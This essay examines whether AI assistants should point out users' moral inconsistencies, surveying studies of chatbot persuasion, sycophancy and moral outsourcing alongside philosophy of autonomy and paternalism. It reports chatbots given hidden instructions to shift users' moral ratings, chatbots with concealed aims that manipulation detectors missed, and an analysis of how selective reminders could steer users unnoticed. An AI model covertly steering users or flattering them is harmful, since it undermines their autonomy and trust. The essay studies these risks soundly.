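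Models are less easily persuaded of moral views far from their own. Wang and Koch (2026), in *Beyond Sycophancy*, asked eight models to judge moral dilemmas on a seven-point scale, then presented each with an argument for a different answer. When that answer was one or two points from the model's own, the models moved 30 to 50% of the way towards it. When it was four or more points away, they moved only 7 to 24% of the way. An assistant that mildly disapproves of secret reading might therefore come to agree with a mother who mildly approves, but not with one who thinks children have no right to privacy. The first mother would then get agreement on a close question, where an independent opinion would have been most useful.

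### When the assistant argues

In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) built two versions of GPT-4o. One reasoned from moral rules that hold whatever the consequences, and the other from what would do the most good overall. In their first study, 124 people judged 20 dilemmas alone. A week later, they discussed each dilemma with one of the two models before judging it again. Two weeks after that, they judged all 20 alone again.

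Simply counting answers would not show whether someone had come to care more about rules or less about consequences. Lyu and colleagues used a method called *process dissociation* to separate the two. In ten of the dilemmas, a harmful act would do more good than harm, so the two ways of reasoning disagree about it. In the other ten, a similar act would do too little good to be worth it, and both ways of reasoning reject it. The method assumes that a person judges by consequences with probability U and, when she doesn't, rejects the harm on principle with probability D. So:

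- When both ways of reasoning reject the act, she rejects it with probability U + (1 − U) × D.
- When they disagree, she rejects it with probability (1 − U) × D.

U is the first proportion minus the second, and D is the second proportion divided by 1 − U. Someone who rejects nine of the ten acts in the first case and five of ten in the second has a U of 0.9 − 0.5, or 0.4, and a D of 0.5 ÷ 0.6, or about 0.83.

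The scores below are rescaled so that they average about zero:

| Average score | Before | After the discussions | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based model: rules (D) | −0.23 | 0.60 | 0.37 |
| Rule-based model: consequences (U) | −0.18 | −0.34 | −0.33 |
| Outcome-based model: rules (D) | −0.25 | −0.30 | −0.15 |
| Outcome-based model: consequences (U) | −0.24 | 0.60 | 0.44 |

Each model clearly raised the score for its own kind of reasoning, and the small changes in the other score could be due to chance. Two weeks later, participants had kept 72% of the increase from the rule-based model and 81% of the increase from the outcome-based one. So the change lasted, which is one test of genuine revision. But participants judged the same 20 dilemmas each time, so some may have remembered their answers, and the study can't show whether they would reason the same way about a new case.

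A second study, with 274 people in the US, tested for effects on other moral questions. Participants discussed the dilemmas with one of the models or judged them without a chatbot. They then rated 11 proposed policies that the models had not discussed, including abortion rights, compulsory vaccination, gun restrictions and the torture of terrorists.

The evidence that the conversations changed people's views of the policies is indirect. The rule-based model raised people's rule scores, and people with higher rule scores liked the policies less. Lyu and colleagues combined these two relationships to estimate how much the conversations affected people's views of the policies through their rule scores. The estimated effect was negative for agreement with ten of the eleven policies and for willingness to vote for all eleven. The largest effect, on agreement with abortion rights, was about half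 a point on a seven-point scale. The outcome-based model had no detectable effect of this kind.

Lyu and colleagues suggest that people who think in terms of rules are reluctant to take part in anything that might be wrong, so they prefer to leave laws as they are. That would explain why the same conversations were linked, through rule scores, to lower support for policies that appeal to opposite political camps. However, random assignment only supports the claim that the conversations affected rule scores, not that rule scores affected views on policies. People with high rule scores may dislike new policies for other reasons. Even if rule scores do affect those views, people who talked to the rule-based model may not have ended up less favourable overall than people who talked to no chatbot.

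Those two models each argued in a fixed direction, but the chatbot in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* argued in a direction that depended on the user's initial view. The 53 participants, recruited through the University of Hong Kong, rated eight acts from 1 (not at all immoral) to 9 (extremely immoral). In one, a manager promotes a relative who performs badly. After each rating, they talked to a chatbot for five minutes. Four of these conversations were about the act, and the other four were about something harmless, such as cats and dogs. In the conversations about the act, the chatbot had hidden instructions to lower any rating above 5 and raise any rating below 5.

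Among the 47 people who took part in the follow-up, high ratings fell from 7.48 to 6.98 straight after the conversation and to 6.81 two weeks later. Low ratings rose from 3.19 to 4.44 and then to 4.67, but that result comes from only 26 people. The average rating of acts that people had not discussed barely changed.

The chatbot nearly always pushed ratings towards the middle of the scale, where unusually high or low ratings tend to drift anyway. The researchers therefore looked separately at acts that people had rated high or low but not discussed. Those ratings held steady during the session, so the immediate effect seems real. By the follow-up, though, the high ratings of undiscussed acts had also fallen. The researchers conclude that the chatbot's effect lasted, but it is hard to say how much of the later difference it caused.

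The researchers infer that participants were unaware of the steering, because they rated this chatbot about as likable and convincing as the one that made small talk. This is weak evidence, because people can notice that a chatbot is trying to change their minds and still enjoy the conversation, and 53 participants are too few to rule out a modest difference in the ratings. The experiment also tested a chatbot that had been secretly told to change people's minds, which may act quite differently from an ordinary assistant.

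### Feeling agreed with and being persuaded

The experiment in *The AI's Poker Face* (Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues, 2026) did include an assistant with no position to defend. People talked aloud with GPT-4o for about ten minutes about whether feminism has gone too far or not far enough. Some talked to a version told to defend one side, though not to persuade, and others to a version with no assigned stance. A control group recorded their own views without talking to an AI. The 616 participants matched the UK population in sex and political affiliation, and rated their opinion before and after from 0 (not far enough) to 10 (too far).

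| GPT-4o's assigned stance | Change in opinion compared with the control group | Conversations classed as sycophantic |
|---|---|---|
| "Not far enough" | −0.96 | 87% |
| None | −0.37 | 98% |
| "Too far" | +0.38 | 87% |

Even when it wasn't told to take a stance, the model moved people towards "not far enough". The study covered only one topic and used a model that OpenAI has since retired, and people may have felt some social pressure to sound supportive of feminism. Still, an assistant can shift its users' opinions without being told to take a side.

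Frantzi and colleagues classed a conversation as sycophantic if the model reinforced the user's opinion and avoided any real challenge, including by softening its disagreement until little was left. Compared with other participants, people in these conversations felt that the model agreed with them more, enjoyed the conversation more and found the model more persuasive, but their opinions did not change more.

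That last result is fairly uncertain. About nine in ten conversations were sycophantic, which leaves few to compare them with, and the study did not assign people to a more or less sycophantic model. The estimated effect was close to zero (−0.05), but the data are compatible with anything from about −0.54 to 0.44. That range includes an effect as large as that of the model with no stance.

Agreement had a large effect on people's judgments of their own disputes but none in the study by Frantzi and colleagues, probably because the two studies varied different things. In the disputes experiment, the agreeing AI told users they were right. Frantzi and colleagues looked mainly at how the model handled the conversation, and it could flatter people while arguing against them. The disputes experiment also found that a warm tone had no effect on people's judgments, and Hruschka and Appel found much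 the same when they compared a blunt chatbot with a receptive one. So what an assistant says about a moral question seems to change people's views, while its manner mostly affects how they feel about the conversation.

People were also poor judges of how well the model argued. When GPT-4o defended "too far", it addressed the reasons of 92% of users who already leaned that way but only about a quarter of those who disagreed. It changed the subject in 55% of these conversations, about twice as often as in the others. Yet participants found it about as persuasive as the other versions. The mother could likewise feel that the assistant had answered her worry about her son when it had only changed the subject.

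### When people ask for a verdict

In all these experiments, the researchers chose the topic or the chatbot's instructions. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked instead at 1.5 million ordinary conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. To protect users' privacy, they had Claude models classify and summarise the conversations. One thing they looked for was users handing their moral judgments over to the assistant, which creates a risk that its values will replace theirs. Anthropic gives these rates:

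| Level | What the user does | Frequency |
|---|---|---|
| Mild | Occasionally asks for the assistant's opinion on values but keeps the final say | 1 in 70 |
| Moderate | Regularly relies on it to decide what is right, or whether she is a good person | 1 in 210 |
| Severe | Systematically leaves moral judgment to it | 1 in 2,100 |

These rates are low, but they apply to a very large number of conversations. At 100 million conversations a day, the figure Sharma and colleagues use as an illustration, a chatbot would have about 48,000 severe cases. The problem is also more common in conversations about personal matters. If distorted beliefs and actions are counted along with distorted values, about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle carried at least a moderate risk, compared with under 1% of those about software.

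In the severe cases, Claude acted as a moral arbiter. It called users' partners "toxic" or "narcissistic", assigned percentages of blame for quarrels and told users to leave. Users asked questions such as "am I wrong?" over dozens of messages and rarely disputed the answers. They sought these verdicts rather than being passively manipulated, and Claude gave them without asking what the users themselves valued.

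Sharma and colleagues found no confirmed case in which a user's values had been distorted, but their method could detect one only if the user came to regret a judgment and told Claude so in the same conversation. It would miss anyone who had adopted Claude's values without noticing. The severity ratings are also approximate. More than 95% of them fell within one level of a human's rating, but one level is a large difference on a four-level scale.

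In a separate set of conversations that users had chosen to rate, the ones with at least a moderate risk got more approval than average. This fits the finding that people prefer an agreeable AI. A company that trains its assistant on such ratings could unintentionally make it more likely to give verdicts.

In this classification, the lowest-risk assistant helps users clarify their own values and offers several perspectives without imposing a judgment. Placing the mother's earlier sentence next to her plan would fit that description, but adding "so you shouldn't look" would not. But a user who has spent months asking Claude whether she is a good person may take even a neutral comparison as a judgment.

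### What these experiments leave out

Like the chatbot experiments on backlash, these experiments do not isolate the effect of pointing out a user's own inconsistency. An assistant that reminds the mother of what she wrote about private messages gives her no verdict or new argument, so it might influence her less than these chatbots would. It might also influence her more, because she can't dismiss her own words as a machine's opinion.

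To test the effect of pointing out inconsistencies, researchers could recruit people whose moral views actually conflict and randomly assign them to three groups. The assistant would show each person in the first group their two conflicting statements side by side. With the second group, it would raise the same moral consideration without mentioning that the person had endorsed it. The third group would get ordinary help. Comparing the first two groups would show how much pointing out the inconsistency adds to raising the consideration alone. Asking participants about new cases some weeks later would show whether any change had lasted and extended to those cases.

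### Steering by choosing what to mention

An assistant could also push users in one direction by pointing out only some of their inconsistencies, even if everything it told them was true.

Suppose that over the past year the mother has also written that she never forgave her own mother for reading her diary, and has criticised a friend for ignoring signs that her daughter was in trouble. The first remark conflicts with reading her son's messages and the second with leaving them alone. If the assistant quotes only the first, she will probably become more hesitant, and if it quotes only the second, more determined. Either way, the assistant would be quoting her accurately and could add that the decision is hers. She wouldn't know that it had chosen between her remarks, so she couldn't object to the choice.

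The effect adds up across many users. Suppose 1,000 parents have each made one remark that supports privacy and one that supports monitoring, and that a reminder of either remark changes the minds of 20% of the parents who see it. If the assistant reminds half of the parents of the first remark and the other half of the second, 100 move towards privacy and 100 towards monitoring. If it reminds all of them only of the remark that supports privacy, 200 move towards privacy and none towards monitoring. These numbers are invented, but the imbalance doesn't depend on them.

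The chatbot in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* worked in a similar way. Its instructions described it as an ethics coach with a "neutral position". It had to stress considerations such as foreseeable harm and neglected alternatives to make a user stricter, or situational pressure and whether the damage could be undone to make a user more lenient. It had to do this through questions and comparisons, without judging the user or revealing its aim. All of these considerations can be relevant to a moral judgment, but the chatbot was biased in which ones it raised. The considerations it raised were general ones rather than the user's own earlier statements.

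Such a bias can arise without anyone intending it. GPT-4o leaned towards one side on feminism without being instructed to, and an assistant with a similar leaning might notice conflicts more readily when they count against the other side. Sycophancy could produce a different bias. If users give better ratings to reminders they like, training on those ratings would favour reminders about conflicts that users can resolve by doing what they already wanted. An assistant trained this way would remind the mother about the friend who ignored the signs, but not about the diary.

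This would be hard to detect by reading conversations one at a time. In *The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026), 1,035 people asked chatbots for everyday advice, and some of the chatbots had hidden aims, such as making users more dependent on AI. The researchers then applied existing methods for detecting manipulative tactics to the conversations, but the results did not track how far people's beliefs had moved. These methods would probably do no better with selective reminders, which need not contain any manipulative language.

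A better check would compare how an assistant treats users whose situations mirror each other. Researchers could write 100 conversations in which a parent who has praised privacy wants to read a child's messages, and 100 in which a parent who has praised close supervision decides not to look. If the assistant pointed out the conflict in 80 of the first set and 30 of the second, it would be steering parents towards privacy, even if every remark it made were accurate. The researchers would have to make the conflicts equally clear in both sets, which itself takes moral judgment, because a difference that excuses one parent might not excuse the other.

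## What respect for autonomy requires

If the mother learned that her assistant had quoted only her remarks that favoured privacy, she could complain that it hadn't let her make up her own mind. Other users might make the same complaint about an assistant that comments on their values without being asked, or one that notices something important and doesn't mention it. They would all be appealing to *autonomy*, which means governing one's own life and beliefs, but with different ideas of what that involves.

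### Four accounts of autonomy

On the simplest view, autonomy is freedom from interference, and a person governs her own life as long as nobody takes away her options. The mother remains free to read the messages whether the assistant points out the conflict or stays silent, so an assistant that only had to avoid interfering could do either. Some philosophers deny that losing options makes people less free. *Why a Virtual Assistant for Moral Enhancement* (Lara, 2021) describes a thought experiment by Julian Savulescu and Ingmar Persson in which a "God Machine" lets people do as they like except when they would cause great harm or injustice. Savulescu and Persson argue that these people would still act freely, and compare them to people whose conscience rules out doing wrong, whom nobody regards as less free than immoral people.

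Someone can also control another person without removing any option. Cholbi (2016) finds this concern in John Stuart Mill, who objected to compulsion but allowed reasoning, persuading and entreating. If autonomy is understood as freedom from manipulation, an influence violates it by bypassing a person's reason, either by exploiting her psychology or by working in a way she can't see. On this view, an assistant may honestly remind the mother of what she wrote, but it may not quote her selectively or steer her towards an open talk with her son without explaining why. Silence isn't normally manipulative, but it would come close if a company had trained its assistant to avoid awkward subjects so that users would keep coming back.

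Lara prefers a more demanding account, on which people govern themselves when they identify, on reflection, with the values behind their actions and have enough confidence and self-control to act on those values. A mother who reads the messages in a panic, against a rule she would keep if she thought about it, does not meet this standard, even though nobody has interfered with her. Neither does a mother who leaves the phone alone because of a rule she would drop if she thought briefly about children. On this account, the assistant has a reason to mention the conflict but no reason to favour either way of resolving it.

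Finally, autonomy may include the authority to decide which questions about oneself other people may raise. A man who has decided not to have children can resent a colleague who asks him to justify it, however polite the colleague and however good his reasons. LSE's *Identity Threat* gives this idea some support. It distinguishes the power to recognise options as worth considering from the powers to choose among them and act on the choice, and argues that recognition does most to set the agenda for what we choose. The mother raised the subject of phone settings, and an assistant that questions her consistency also puts her character up for discussion.

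But an assistant that notices the conflict and says nothing has also decided what she will consider, and she can't decline to discuss a question she doesn't know about. This account therefore gives a strong reason not to question her at length, but a much weaker reason not to make a brief remark she can ignore.

Her son has a claim to autonomy too. Reading his messages in secret influences his life in a way he can't see, and it takes away his control over who knows what about him. If she does it for his own good, she is treating him paternalistically. Parents may sometimes do that to a sixteen-year-old, but her authority over her own life doesn't settle whether she may do it to him.

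### The argument for speaking

The account based on reflection leads to a short argument against silence:

1. Governing one's own life includes living by commitments one endorses on reflection.
2. Nobody can reflect on a conflict they have not noticed.
3. An assistant that notices a conflict and says nothing leaves the person less able to reflect on it.
4. So the assistant should speak.

One could object that most people have never examined most of their commitments. A woman who visits her father every Sunday because her parents raised her to do such things is still running her own life. Defenders of the argument can reply that autonomy requires only that her commitments would survive reflection. A conflict between two commitments is evidence that one of them might not, so it is a good place to start reflecting.

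An objection based on self-control, the other half of Lara's account, is harder to answer. Suppose a man has given up gambling and keeps to his rule, "I never bet", partly by refusing to reconsider it. An assistant points out that he bought a raffle ticket for his daughter's school. He could conclude that his rule already has exceptions and place a bet that evening. Reflecting on his rule would then have weakened his self-control. Some commitments work only because people don't question them, and an assistant can't easily tell which ones.

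Nobody can reflect on a conflict they haven't noticed, but people can notice conflicts without help, as some participants in *Fallible but improvable* apparently did. The mother may also have thought about the exception for parents long ago and settled it for herself. In that case the assistant would tell her nothing new, though she would lose only the few seconds it takes to read the remark.

Whether silence leaves her less able to reflect depends on what we compare it with. A stranger on a train who hears her contradict herself and says nothing fails to increase her autonomy but doesn't reduce it. The assistant, however, is helping her with the phone. Without it, she might have spent an hour looking for the right settings and had second thoughts while looking. She may also take its ready help as approval, as people often do with neutral replies. An assistant that gives her instructions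 without mentioning the conflict could therefore leave her less able to reflect than if she had no assistant, though this wouldn't be true if she had only asked for a recipe.

Even then, the conclusion is stronger than the premises support. They show only that the assistant has a reason to speak, which other reasons can outweigh. If the conflict isn't real, pointing it out makes the user spend time on a problem she doesn't have. The argument would also apply to every conflict in years of stored conversations, and an assistant that raised them all would be unusable. The argument is strongest for conflicts that bear on something the user is about to do.

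### The argument for waiting to be asked

The opposing argument starts from how it feels to have someone go through your values uninvited:

1. Scrutinising someone's values unasked implies that she can't manage them herself.
2. This can be disrespectful even if one offers her nothing but reasons.
3. Friends may do it because of their relationship with her, and an assistant has no such relationship.
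4. So the assistant should wait to be asked.

Tsai (2014), in *Rational Persuasion as Paternalism*, argues that, contrary to what philosophers have often assumed, just reasoning with a person can be paternalistic. This is so, on Tsai's account, when the reasoning is motivated by distrust of her judgment, conveys that distrust, and intrudes on something that is hers to decide. For example, a student tells her uncle that she has chosen to become a nurse, and over the next week he sends her four articles about nurses' pay. Even if every article is accurate, he shows by sending them that he doubts she looked into the pay herself.

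Not every unrequested remark conveys distrust, though. A colleague who says "you've booked two meetings for three o'clock" is pointing out a slip anyone could make. The mother may have written her sentence about private messages months ago, and there is no shame in forgetting it. Tsai adds in *Paternalism and Intimate Relationships* that the objection is to being treated as incompetent, not merely to feeling insulted, since people can feel insulted for reasons unrelated to how others treat them. A mother who hears an accusation in a neutral reminder may be upset without having been wronged. She would have a better complaint about "Have you thought about how your son would feel?", which suggests that she hasn't.

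Silence can also convey distrust. Galley (2026), in *The Ethics of Persuasion*, starts from the premise that trying to change people's minds with reasons is an essential way of recognising them as rational agents. If that is right, an assistant that kept quiet because the mother seemed too upset to think clearly would be making the judgment about her that Tsai objects to. It would not be making that judgment if it kept quiet because it wasn't sure the conflict was real.

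Philosophers who agree with Tsai that giving reasons can be wrong disagree about why. Harter (2017) argues in *Rational Persuasion, Paternalism, and Respect* that it is wrong when it goes against the person's will. On this view, a mother who writes "just the settings, please" can object to even the most respectful reminder, while one who has asked her assistant to be frank can't object to a blunt one. On Tsai's view, the assistant must also consider what its remark implies about the mother. Harter's view is easier to apply because an assistant can ask users what they want, but it gives little guidance on the many users who have never said.

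The charge of paternalism also has limits. Paternalism means acting for the person's own good. Bondy (2024) argues that rational persuasion, if paternalistic at all, is epistemically paternalistic, meaning that it interferes with someone's inquiry in order to improve her thinking. But a reminder about the son's privacy would be largely for his sake, and to that extent it isn't paternalistic. The charge fits better when a user's conflict concerns only herself. Suppose a woman who believes that everyone has a duty to develop their talents asks for help declining a place at a music college. An assistant that brought up the duty would intrude on a decision that is almost entirely hers.

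### Whether an assistant needs a friend's licence

Tsai argues that the closer two people are, the easier it is to justify one intervening for the other's good. A friend may hide your cigarettes, and a wife may swap her husband's cardigan for a blazer just before he leaves for a job interview. It would be outrageous for a stranger to do either. Tsai attributes the difference to shared history, mutual knowledge, joint projects, and trust and vulnerability on both sides. An assistant with a memory may hold a lot of information about the mother, but she knows nothing comparable about it, and it has never confided in her.

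An AI assistant isn't the user's friend. But reminding her that her moral views conflict should need less permission than a friend would need to hide her cigarettes, because a reminder takes nothing away from her. A pharmacist who has never met her may warn her that two medicines don't mix, and she would be angry to find out later that he had noticed and said nothing. The pharmacist's permission comes from his job. Nobody has clearly given a general-purpose assistant the job of checking people's moral views, so the comparison shows only that permission can come from something other than friendship.

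Distance can even make an intervention less insulting. Turner (2024), in *Paternalism at a Distance*, argues that the state's distance from its citizens gives its paternalism an advantage over paternalism between individuals. Tsai similarly observes that an official announcing that Americans need to save more is different from your in-law telling you that you do. An assistant applies one company's policy to a huge number of people, as a government does, but it would quote the mother's own words back to her, as an in-law might. It could keep the advantage of distance by showing every parent who asks about secret monitoring the same note on how teenagers may react. The mother would probably find this less insulting, but she wouldn't learn that her plan conflicts with her own principle.

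Huang, Stodolska and Sultana (2026), in *Emotional Support with Conversational AI*, analysed Reddit discussions and found that people turned to chatbots partly because they were anonymous, non-judgmental and free of the obligations that come with confiding in a friend. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that people who posted there may not be typical users. Still, an assistant that brought up old remarks unasked could lose the trust of people who had talked to it because it didn't judge them. However, the support people described included prompts to reflect, so they didn't want only agreement.

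An assistant that waits until asked will stay silent in the cases where it could tell the mother something new, because she can't ask about a conflict she hasn't noticed. One solution is to ask users in advance whether they want such conflicts pointed out. Friends sometimes say "tell me if I'm being a hypocrite", and a user could say the same to an assistant. A later reminder would then not go against the user's will, because they had asked for it. However, the people who agree to this will mostly be those who already examine their views.

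For everyone else, neither argument is decisive. An assistant has more reason to speak when the user is about to act and someone else will bear the consequences, as in the phone example, and more reason to wait when the conflict concerns only the user's own life. Both arguments support keeping the remark short and easy to ignore.

### The Socratic assistant

In *Artificial Intelligence as a Socratic Assistant for Moral Enhancement*, Lara and Deckers (2019) design an assistant whose whole purpose is to question its users. They object that an adviser like Giubilini and Savulescu's leaves people too passive. Once the user has entered her values, she can only accept or reject the advice. She needn't understand how the advice follows from her values, and if the machine broke down, she would decide no better than before.

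In their alternative, the user first proposes an answer to a moral problem. The assistant then checks her facts, concepts and logic, with questions such as "What do you mean with this word?" and "Are you aware that both assertions are contradictory?" It also explains the main ethical theories' positions on the problem. It might even use sensors to warn her that she is too tired or hungry to decide well. The user always makes the final decision.

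The assistant would do better to start by asking the mother what she meant by "always", since that determines whether she has contradicted herself. Asking whether she is aware of a contradiction assumes that there is one.

Lara's 2021 paper develops the design and calls it SocrAI. Lara expects the questioning to increase users' autonomy, because they would reach their own judgments and gradually learn to do so without help. He accepts that many would find it unpleasant. In Plato's early dialogues, Socrates claims to be ignorant while showing that other people are too, and they often become hostile. In the *Theaetetus*, Socrates compares himself to a midwife who helps others give birth to wisdom that he doesn't have. Lara hopes that people would welcome an assistant modelled on the midwife, but concedes that only those who see some value in an examined life would be willing to take part. The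 mother never agreed to be questioned this way, so even if SocrAI may question a willing student, it doesn't follow that a chatbot may do the same to her.

The two papers differ on how friendly the assistant should be. Lara and Deckers suggested that software could gain people's trust by showing personality traits similar to theirs. Lara later rejected this approach. SocrAI would have no human or animal form and wouldn't imitate emotions, because attachment could make users dependent on it or easier to manipulate. By that standard, today's warm, chatty assistants are badly designed for moral questioning, although the experiments on sycophancy found that a warm tone made little difference to people's judgments.

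Lara seems less cautious about the questions themselves. He sees no problem if SocrAI learns that it gets better results by following a user's argument to its end than by pointing out her inaccuracies. Teachers do this so that students discover the mistake themselves. But if a user doesn't know that the questions are leading somewhere, they influence her in a way she can't see, which is one of the marks of manipulation that Lara describes. A mother asking about phone settings has no reason to expect such questions, unlike a student who has chosen a Socratic teacher.

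### Whether a demand for consistency is neutral

Lara wants SocrAI to be neutral about substantive values and to enforce only procedural ones, such as consistency, precision and respect for facts. He considers the objection that this would make people better at arguing without making them better people, and replies that these requirements would rule out many of the most widely accepted moral positions. That answers the charge that the requirements are empty, but it makes them look less neutral, because although they apply to everyone equally, some people will fail them far more often than others.

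Lara and Deckers themselves explain why valuing consistency takes more than logic. They imagine Geoff, who approves of other people cooking and eating mussels. To be consistent, he must also approve of doing so himself. But the word "good" doesn't mean "consistent", so someone who denies that consistency is good makes no logical error. Lara and Deckers use this to argue that a computer can't make its own moral judgments, because it applies the principle of consistency only if someone has programmed it to. It also follows that whoever programs a Socratic assistant to look for contradictions has made a value judgment on behalf of its users.

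How controversial that judgment is depends on what the assistant asks of the mother. If it asks her not to believe three claims that can't all be true, few people will object, because people want their beliefs to be true. If it asks her to treat similar cases alike, it needs a view about which differences matter, and people with different moral outlooks disagree about that. Someone who thinks family ties change what we owe each other will see a large difference between a son and a colleague, but a strict impartialist may see none.

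Lara and Deckers go further and ask for a single ultimate criterion behind all of a person's judgments. Suppose someone defends one act because it makes everyone happier, and another because it respects a person regardless of the effect on happiness. Lara and Deckers's assistant would ask her for a higher criterion that reconciles the two. Value pluralists such as Queloz would say there may not be one, and that she has done nothing wrong by caring about both. Lara calls himself a pluralist because he thinks several irreconcilable positions can pass SocrAI's tests. This lets different people hold different views, but the assistant he proposed with Deckers would still push each person towards a unified system. If the mother says that privacy and safety both matter and she has no formula for weighing them, she shouldn't have to invent one.

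Even a mild check for contradictions affects some people more than others. Someone whose religion or upbringing taught her morality as a set of firm rules will say "always" and "never" a lot, which gives the assistant more chances to find a contradiction. It will almost never find one in a person who answers every moral question with "it depends", though he may behave worse. Over time, users could learn that the easiest way to avoid these remarks is to stop stating principles.

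Another of the assistant's proposed questions, "Do you know that this is not a common value?", would put similar pressure on people with unusual views. In the eighteenth century, it would have challenged opponents of slavery more often than its defenders. In *AI Moral Enhancement*, Volkman and Gabriels (2023) warn that an AI that always complied with existing norms could hold back moral progress. They give the example of Rosa Parks, who broke the law in 1955 by refusing to give up her bus seat to a white passenger.

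Volkman and Gabriels still defend asking people to be consistent and well informed, which they call a minimal commitment. They accept that a user who starts with bad values could become "more consistently wrong", but they think clearer thinking would improve most people's moral views. This defence seems more honest than claiming to be neutral. A designer could tell users that the assistant is designed to encourage consistency, explain why, and let them disagree.

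### Showing and telling

An assistant with values of its own can still let people think for themselves. Landes and colleagues compare two ways of learning that it is raining. You can take a friend's word for it, or he can point at the window so that you look for yourself. They want artificial moral advisers to do the moral equivalent of pointing at the window, and call such advisers "inspiration machines", as opposed to "authority machines", which would just tell people what to do.

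Some of their reasons concern the user herself. Someone who takes it on trust that an act is wrong may not know what to do in a slightly different case, and people develop good character by practising moral judgment, much as they learn a language. O'Neill, Klincewicz and Kemmer (2022), in *Ethical Issues with Artificial Ethics Assistants*, give the example of Flora, who is cutting down on meat and wonders whether to eat the chicken her grandmother has cooked for her. If she eats it only because an assistant said so, and never sees that she is showing gratitude, she will be no better able to decide for herself at the next family dinner. Landes and colleagues add a social reason, taken from the philosopher Iskra Fileva. A community works out its morality together, and people who never use their own judgment benefit from that work without contributing to it.

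This supports quoting the mother's sentence without adding a verdict. She doesn't need to trust the assistant's ethics to compare what she wrote with what she plans to do, because she can see both for herself. The comparison isn't entirely neutral, since the assistant chose what to compare, but she can reject that choice too.

Whether a remark works as an inspiration depends on how the user takes it, which a designer can only partly control. Phrasing it as a question isn't enough. Landes and colleagues give the example "are you sure you want to order steak instead of vegan pizza?", which most people would hear as an instruction. A user can also treat a plain assertion as something to argue with. She may obey an assistant she sees as an expert, and she will ignore one she thinks is talking nonsense. Landes and colleagues also compare a co-worker who makes his usual joke that you got your statistics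 wrong with a trained statistician who asks if you ran the right tests. Most people would go back and check only after the statistician's question. Users who already ask Claude for verdicts on their relationships would probably take almost any comment as a ruling.

Sometimes the right answer also matters more than the user's growth. Landes and colleagues ask whether people become better moral agents, not whether they end up doing the right thing. But if the mother is about to do something that will badly hurt her son, he might prefer that she take someone's word that it's wrong than learn from the experience. O'Neill and colleagues allow that deferring to another person can be acceptable when the stakes are low, or when we can't resolve a hard question and others can reasonably be expected to do better. They doubt that this extends to an AI, which nobody can hold to account for its advice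 in the way we can a friend.

### Several advisers instead of one

Volkman and Gabriels think the Socratic assistant is too bland. They point out that the real Socrates had opinions and was "a philosopher, not a neutral librarian". They propose a set of AI mentors trained in different traditions, such as a virtual Socrates, Epictetus and Confucius, which would argue with the user and with each other. None would have to pretend to be neutral, because the user would know each mentor's tradition and could hear the others' objections. They compare the system to a library of books that talk back, and the user would decide what to take from it.

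A Confucian mentor might ask the mother what parents and children owe each other, while a Stoic mentor might ask how much control she has over her son's safety. Either question could help her more than hearing that two of her statements conflict. If the mentors disagreed about whether the statements conflict, she would also learn that the conflict depends on a moral view she is free to reject.

Having several mentors would not remove the designer's influence, though. Someone has to decide which traditions to include, and a single underlying model could give all the mentors the same blind spots. A user who wants permission can keep asking until she finds a mentor who gives it. The proposal would also take users a lot of time. Volkman and Gabriels accept this, and say that a philosopher's proper role is to make things harder. That suits someone who has set aside an evening to think about privacy,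 but a frightened parent who wants to know which button to press will probably skip the debate.

### What the assistant has to know

All of these designs work better the more the assistant knows about its user's values, but that knowledge creates privacy risks. O'Neill and colleagues describe a "moral psychologist" function, in which an assistant finds patterns in a person's judgments and points out apparent conflicts among her beliefs or between her beliefs and actions. To do this, it needs a detailed record of what she thinks is right and wrong. They note that landlords, employers, fiancés and divorce lawyers would like to see such records. If the mother and the boy's father went to court over custody, his lawyer could use a record of her condemning people who read private messages, and then planning to do it herself, against her.

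If autonomy means having authority over questions about oneself, keeping the file is a problem even if it never leaks. She typed the sentence to get a letter written, not to start a file on her character. An assistant that looked for conflicts only within a single conversation wouldn't need the file.

O'Neill and colleagues also argue that no assistant can be fully personal. Its designers choose how it represents values and orders options, and users can't inspect most of those choices. A user who wanted an assistant to hold her to her own standards could never be sure that it was doing so. Richter (2026) similarly warns in *Limitations of Computational Morality* that chatbots' ethical assumptions usually stay hidden, and cites research in which recent versions of ChatGPT gave mostly utilitarian answers to moral dilemmas. A utilitarian assistant might treat the mother's principle as a rule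 of thumb and see no conflict worth mentioning.

Richter's deeper worry is that technology tends to remove the resistance people need to develop critical judgment. Good friends and teachers sometimes disapprove of our ideas, which a sycophantic assistant rarely does. This is a reason for an assistant to point out inconsistencies, but Richter also thinks that people form and test their moral judgments in dealing with one another, and that someone who gets moral advice only from an AI is less likely to question it. An assistant can offer the mother some resistance by mentioning the conflict, but it won't expect an answer the next time they talk, as a friend who had heard her say both things would.

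## When to speak, when to stay silent and when to defer

The arguments from autonomy give an assistant reasons both to speak and to wait. In practice, the companies that train assistants choose between the two, and some publish documents describing how they want their models to behave. Kembery, Lambert and colleagues (2026) point out in *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs* that hardly any independent guidance exists for writing such documents.

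### What OpenAI asks of its models

The first version of OpenAI's Model Spec, from May 2024, included the principle "Don't try to change anyone's mind". According to OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec* (2024), the assistant should "inform, not influence" and make users feel that it respects their opinions. In OpenAI's example, a user hears what scientists think about the shape of the Earth and insists that it is flat. The ideal reply is that everyone is entitled to their own beliefs and the assistant isn't there to persuade anyone. OpenAI asked for feedback on this principle in particular because it wasn't sure how far a model should go to avoid reinforcing misinformation.

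Informing and influencing are hard to separate when the information is something the user wrote. An assistant that quotes the mother's sentence about private messages only informs her, but the quotation might well change her mind. A model that followed the 2024 principle cautiously would probably have kept quiet. By February 2025, under the heading "Seek the truth together", OpenAI wanted its models to help users make their own best decisions without steering them.

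The version of 29 October 2026 comes closer to recommending that the assistant speak. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes a passage about users who might, on reflection, regret sending an angry email or see that a harder choice better serves their deeper commitments. When appropriate, GPT (the document's new name for the assistant) can "surface these considerations and help the user reflect". But it must not treat its prediction of what a user might eventually decide as a decision the user has already made. So GPT could bring up the mother's earlier view. It couldn't withhold the phone settings just because it expects her to regret looking, though it might still refuse for her son's sake.

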